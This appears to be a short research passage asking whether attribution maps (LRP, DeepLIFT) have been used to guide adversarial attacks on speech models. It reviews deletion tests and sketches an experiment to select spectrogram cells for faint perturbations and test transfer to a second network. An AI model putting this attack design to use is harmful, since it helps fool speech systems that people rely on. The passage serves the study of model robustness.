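None of these attacks uses LRP or DeepLIFT to choose where to alter the sound. A search of arXiv found no audio attacks guided by LRP, and it's unclear whether anyone has tried DeepLIFT.

The closest evidence comes from deletion tests by Becker and colleagues, who used LRP, and Gupta and colleagues, who used DeepLIFT. Removing parts of the sound chosen using the maps did more harm than removing random parts in Becker's test and, for one speech synthesiser, in Gupta's. But removing sound is a much larger change than adding faint noise.

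Becker and colleagues came closer to an attack when they used LRP maps to decide to shift the pitch of the voices, but the shift was so large that a listener would notice it. They also applied it to every recording, so they didn't need the map to choose where to perturb each one.

A direct test would run the same gradient attack on equal numbers of spectrogram cells chosen by LRP, by DeepLIFT, by loudness and at random, with the same limit on audible noise. Testing the perturbed audio on a second network would show whether any advantage from using attribution carries over to a transfer attack. This is doubtful, because attribution maps from retrained speech networks agree poorly with each other.
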